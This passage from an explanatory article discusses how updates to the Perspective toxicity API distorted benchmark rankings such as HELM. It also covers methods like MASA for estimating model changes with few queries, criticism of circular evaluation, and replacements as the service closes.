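The update also affected HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models. HELM had scored each model's output when it added the model, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. After rescoring the output of all 37 models, Pozzobon and colleagues found that 13 had a different share of toxic output and 24 had a different rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place (a lower share ranks higher).

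The number of rank changes makes the effect look larger than it was. Text-curie-001's share of toxic output fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. After rescoring, the models in 17th and 34th place were 1.8 percentage points apart, so a small change in this share could move a model many places, though the least toxic models hardly moved.

Rescoring only the models' output creates another error. Researchers usually report separate results for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If they keep the 2020 labels, the "toxic" group includes thousands of prompts that the newer version of Perspective scores as non-toxic. Those prompts lead to milder continuations, so the models look safer than they would if the prompts had been rescored too.

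### Separating a new model from new traffic

A site that uses an API may notice that the service is flagging more comments. Either the model or the comments could have changed. To find out, the site can save a set of texts and score it again later. If $F_m(D)$ is the share of texts in set $D$ that model version $m$ flags, the total change has two parts:

$$F_{\text{new}}(D_{\text{new}}) - F_{\text{old}}(D_{\text{old}}) = \underbrace{F_{\text{new}}(D_{\text{old}}) - F_{\text{old}}(D_{\text{old}})}_{\text{new model}} + \underbrace{F_{\text{new}}(D_{\text{new}}) - F_{\text{new}}(D_{\text{old}})}_{\text{new traffic}}$$

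Suppose the API flagged 6% of a site's comments in January and 9% in June. If the site resubmits the January comments in June and the API now flags 8% of them, the change in the model accounts for two percentage points of the rise and the change in traffic for the other one.

The split depends on which comments the site uses to compare the models. The new version may treat June's slang differently from anything in the January set, and once the company has withdrawn the old version, the site cannot run it on June's comments. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set like the January set for benchmarks such as HELM. If the control set's scores change, the benchmark should rescore every model.

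A rise from 6% to 8% on the same comments doesn't show whether the new version is better. To find out, the site needs labels, and if the API is paid, it may also want to limit its queries. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this purpose called MASA. It estimates the change in a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often each true label receives each predicted label.

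The method needs a labelled data set and the matrix from an earlier test. It first divides the data by true label and by difficulty, which a cheap model can estimate. For the group of texts with true label $i$ and difficulty $k$, let $p_{ik}$ be its share of the data and $\mu_{ikj}$ the share of its texts that the API now gives label $j$. The change in each cell of the matrix is

$$\Delta C_{ij} = \sum_k p_{ik}\,\mu_{ikj} - C^{\text{old}}_{ij}.$$

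Only $\mu_{ikj}$ is unknown. A few queries are enough for a group that almost always gets the same prediction, while a group with mixed predictions needs more. The best number of queries for each group is therefore proportional to

$$p_{ik}\,\sigma_{ik}, \qquad \sigma_{ik}^2 = 1 - \sum_j \mu_{ikj}^2.$$

The table applies this rule to an invented toxicity test with 1,000 queries.

| Texts | Share of data | Share flagged by the API | Queries in proportion to share | Queries by the rule |
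|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, easy | 70% | 1% | 700 | 383 |
| Harmless, hard | 20% | 20% | 200 | 440 |
| Toxic, easy | 5% | 98% | 50 | 39 |
| Toxic, hard | 5% | 50% | 50 | 138 |

With these figures, the rule's estimate is as precise as one from about 1,600 queries spread in proportion to the groups' sizes. A tester doesn't know the API's current flag rates, so MASA starts with two queries per group and updates its estimates after each answer. It then queries the group where another answer should help most, with a bonus for groups it has rarely tried.

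Chen and colleagues tested APIs for sentiment, speech and facial emotion on fixed data sets in 2020 and again in 2021. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 cases, and sometimes it fell. Amazon's sentiment service, for example, improved on three data sets and got worse on a fourth. In those 12 cases, the sampling method MASA needed 51% to 94% fewer queries than ordinary sampling to estimate the change with the same precision.

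None of these APIs was a toxicity classifier. In a toxicity test, the rule would give rare toxic texts few queries because it aims to estimate the whole matrix precisely. A tester who cares mainly about missed abuse would have to give those errors extra weight, which the method allows.

*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) extends adaptive query selection to fairness audits, including those based on AUC, and reports needing far fewer queries than three simpler sampling methods. Using fewer queries doesn't make the texts more representative, though. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) warns that an audit can over- or underestimate a disparity if its queries differ from what the system's users send. It proposes that several auditors combine their results, sharing only summary statistics so that each can keep its texts private.

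### Perspective as label source and judge

Errors in a single API could spread to many studies. Of the 241 papers in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, 50 used Perspective to study online discussion, 83 compared it with other classifiers, and others used it to filter training data or evaluate language models.

Hartmann and colleagues object that many researchers treated its scores as more meaningful than they were. If a score $s$ were a correct probability under the even split of toxic and non-toxic text that Jigsaw used for normalisation, the probability at a prevalence of $\pi$ would follow from

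$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

A score of 0.8 would then mean a 26% chance of toxicity on a site where 8% of comments are toxic, and a 4% chance where 1% are. This correction assumes that only the prevalence differs. The review also cites a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so abuse after that point would not have affected the score. Jigsaw's documentation did not mention this limit.

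Their most serious criticism is of circular evaluation. Some researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels, or to choose a language model's training data, and then used Perspective to evaluate the result. If Perspective labels 90% of texts correctly, a classifier that gives the same label on 98% of texts will look 98% accurate, although its true accuracy is between 88% and 92%. A better classifier that is right on 95% of texts would rank lower, because it would agree with Perspective on at most 95% of them.

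Filtering has a similar effect. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless text in African American English, a language model trained on the filtered data may handle the dialect badly. Perspective's toxicity scores won't show this, because they don't measure what the model has failed to learn. The review describes how such loops arise, but doesn't count how many of the 241 papers contain one or measure how much the loops changed results.

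Hartmann and colleagues qualify their criticism of Perspective by noting that its faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published model descriptions, training data and its own bias tests. No comparable evidence exists for closed competitors, so Perspective's longer list of known faults doesn't mean it was worse. The five-service audit supports this point: Google's and Microsoft's services had lower AUCs than Perspective on all four data sets.

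### What remains after the closure

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets, ahead of the service's closure. They collected scores for toxicity and five narrower attributes between May and August 2026. The archive covers Civil Comments, HateCheck, HateDay, ToxicChat and RealToxicityPrompts, among others. It contains record IDs and scores but not the texts, which users must get from the original data sets. Some texts will be impossible to recover, for example if a data set lists only tweet IDs and the tweets have since been deleted.

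Developers can still use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, at any threshold and for any group that the data set labels. Researchers can also compare the 2026 scores for RealToxicityPrompts with those from 2020 and 2023. But the archive can't supply scores for new texts or recover versions that Jigsaw replaced before 2026. Perspective never identified its versions, so the date of each request is the only record of which version produced a score.

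The obvious replacements for Perspective have some of the same problems. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's public data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's endpoint is free, but according to the review, the name "omni-moderation-latest" can refer to a different model after an update. OpenAI also gives the current model a dated name, which researchers can at least record. A guard model with downloadable weights can't change without its user's knowledge, but its results also depend on the written policy, so researchers have to publish the policy's exact wording.

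Switching to a general language model would not preserve Perspective's standard either. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that such models often disagree markedly about the same content. Until 31 December, a site can score its own recent comments with both Perspective and its new classifier to find a threshold at which the new classifier flags about as many comments as Perspective did.
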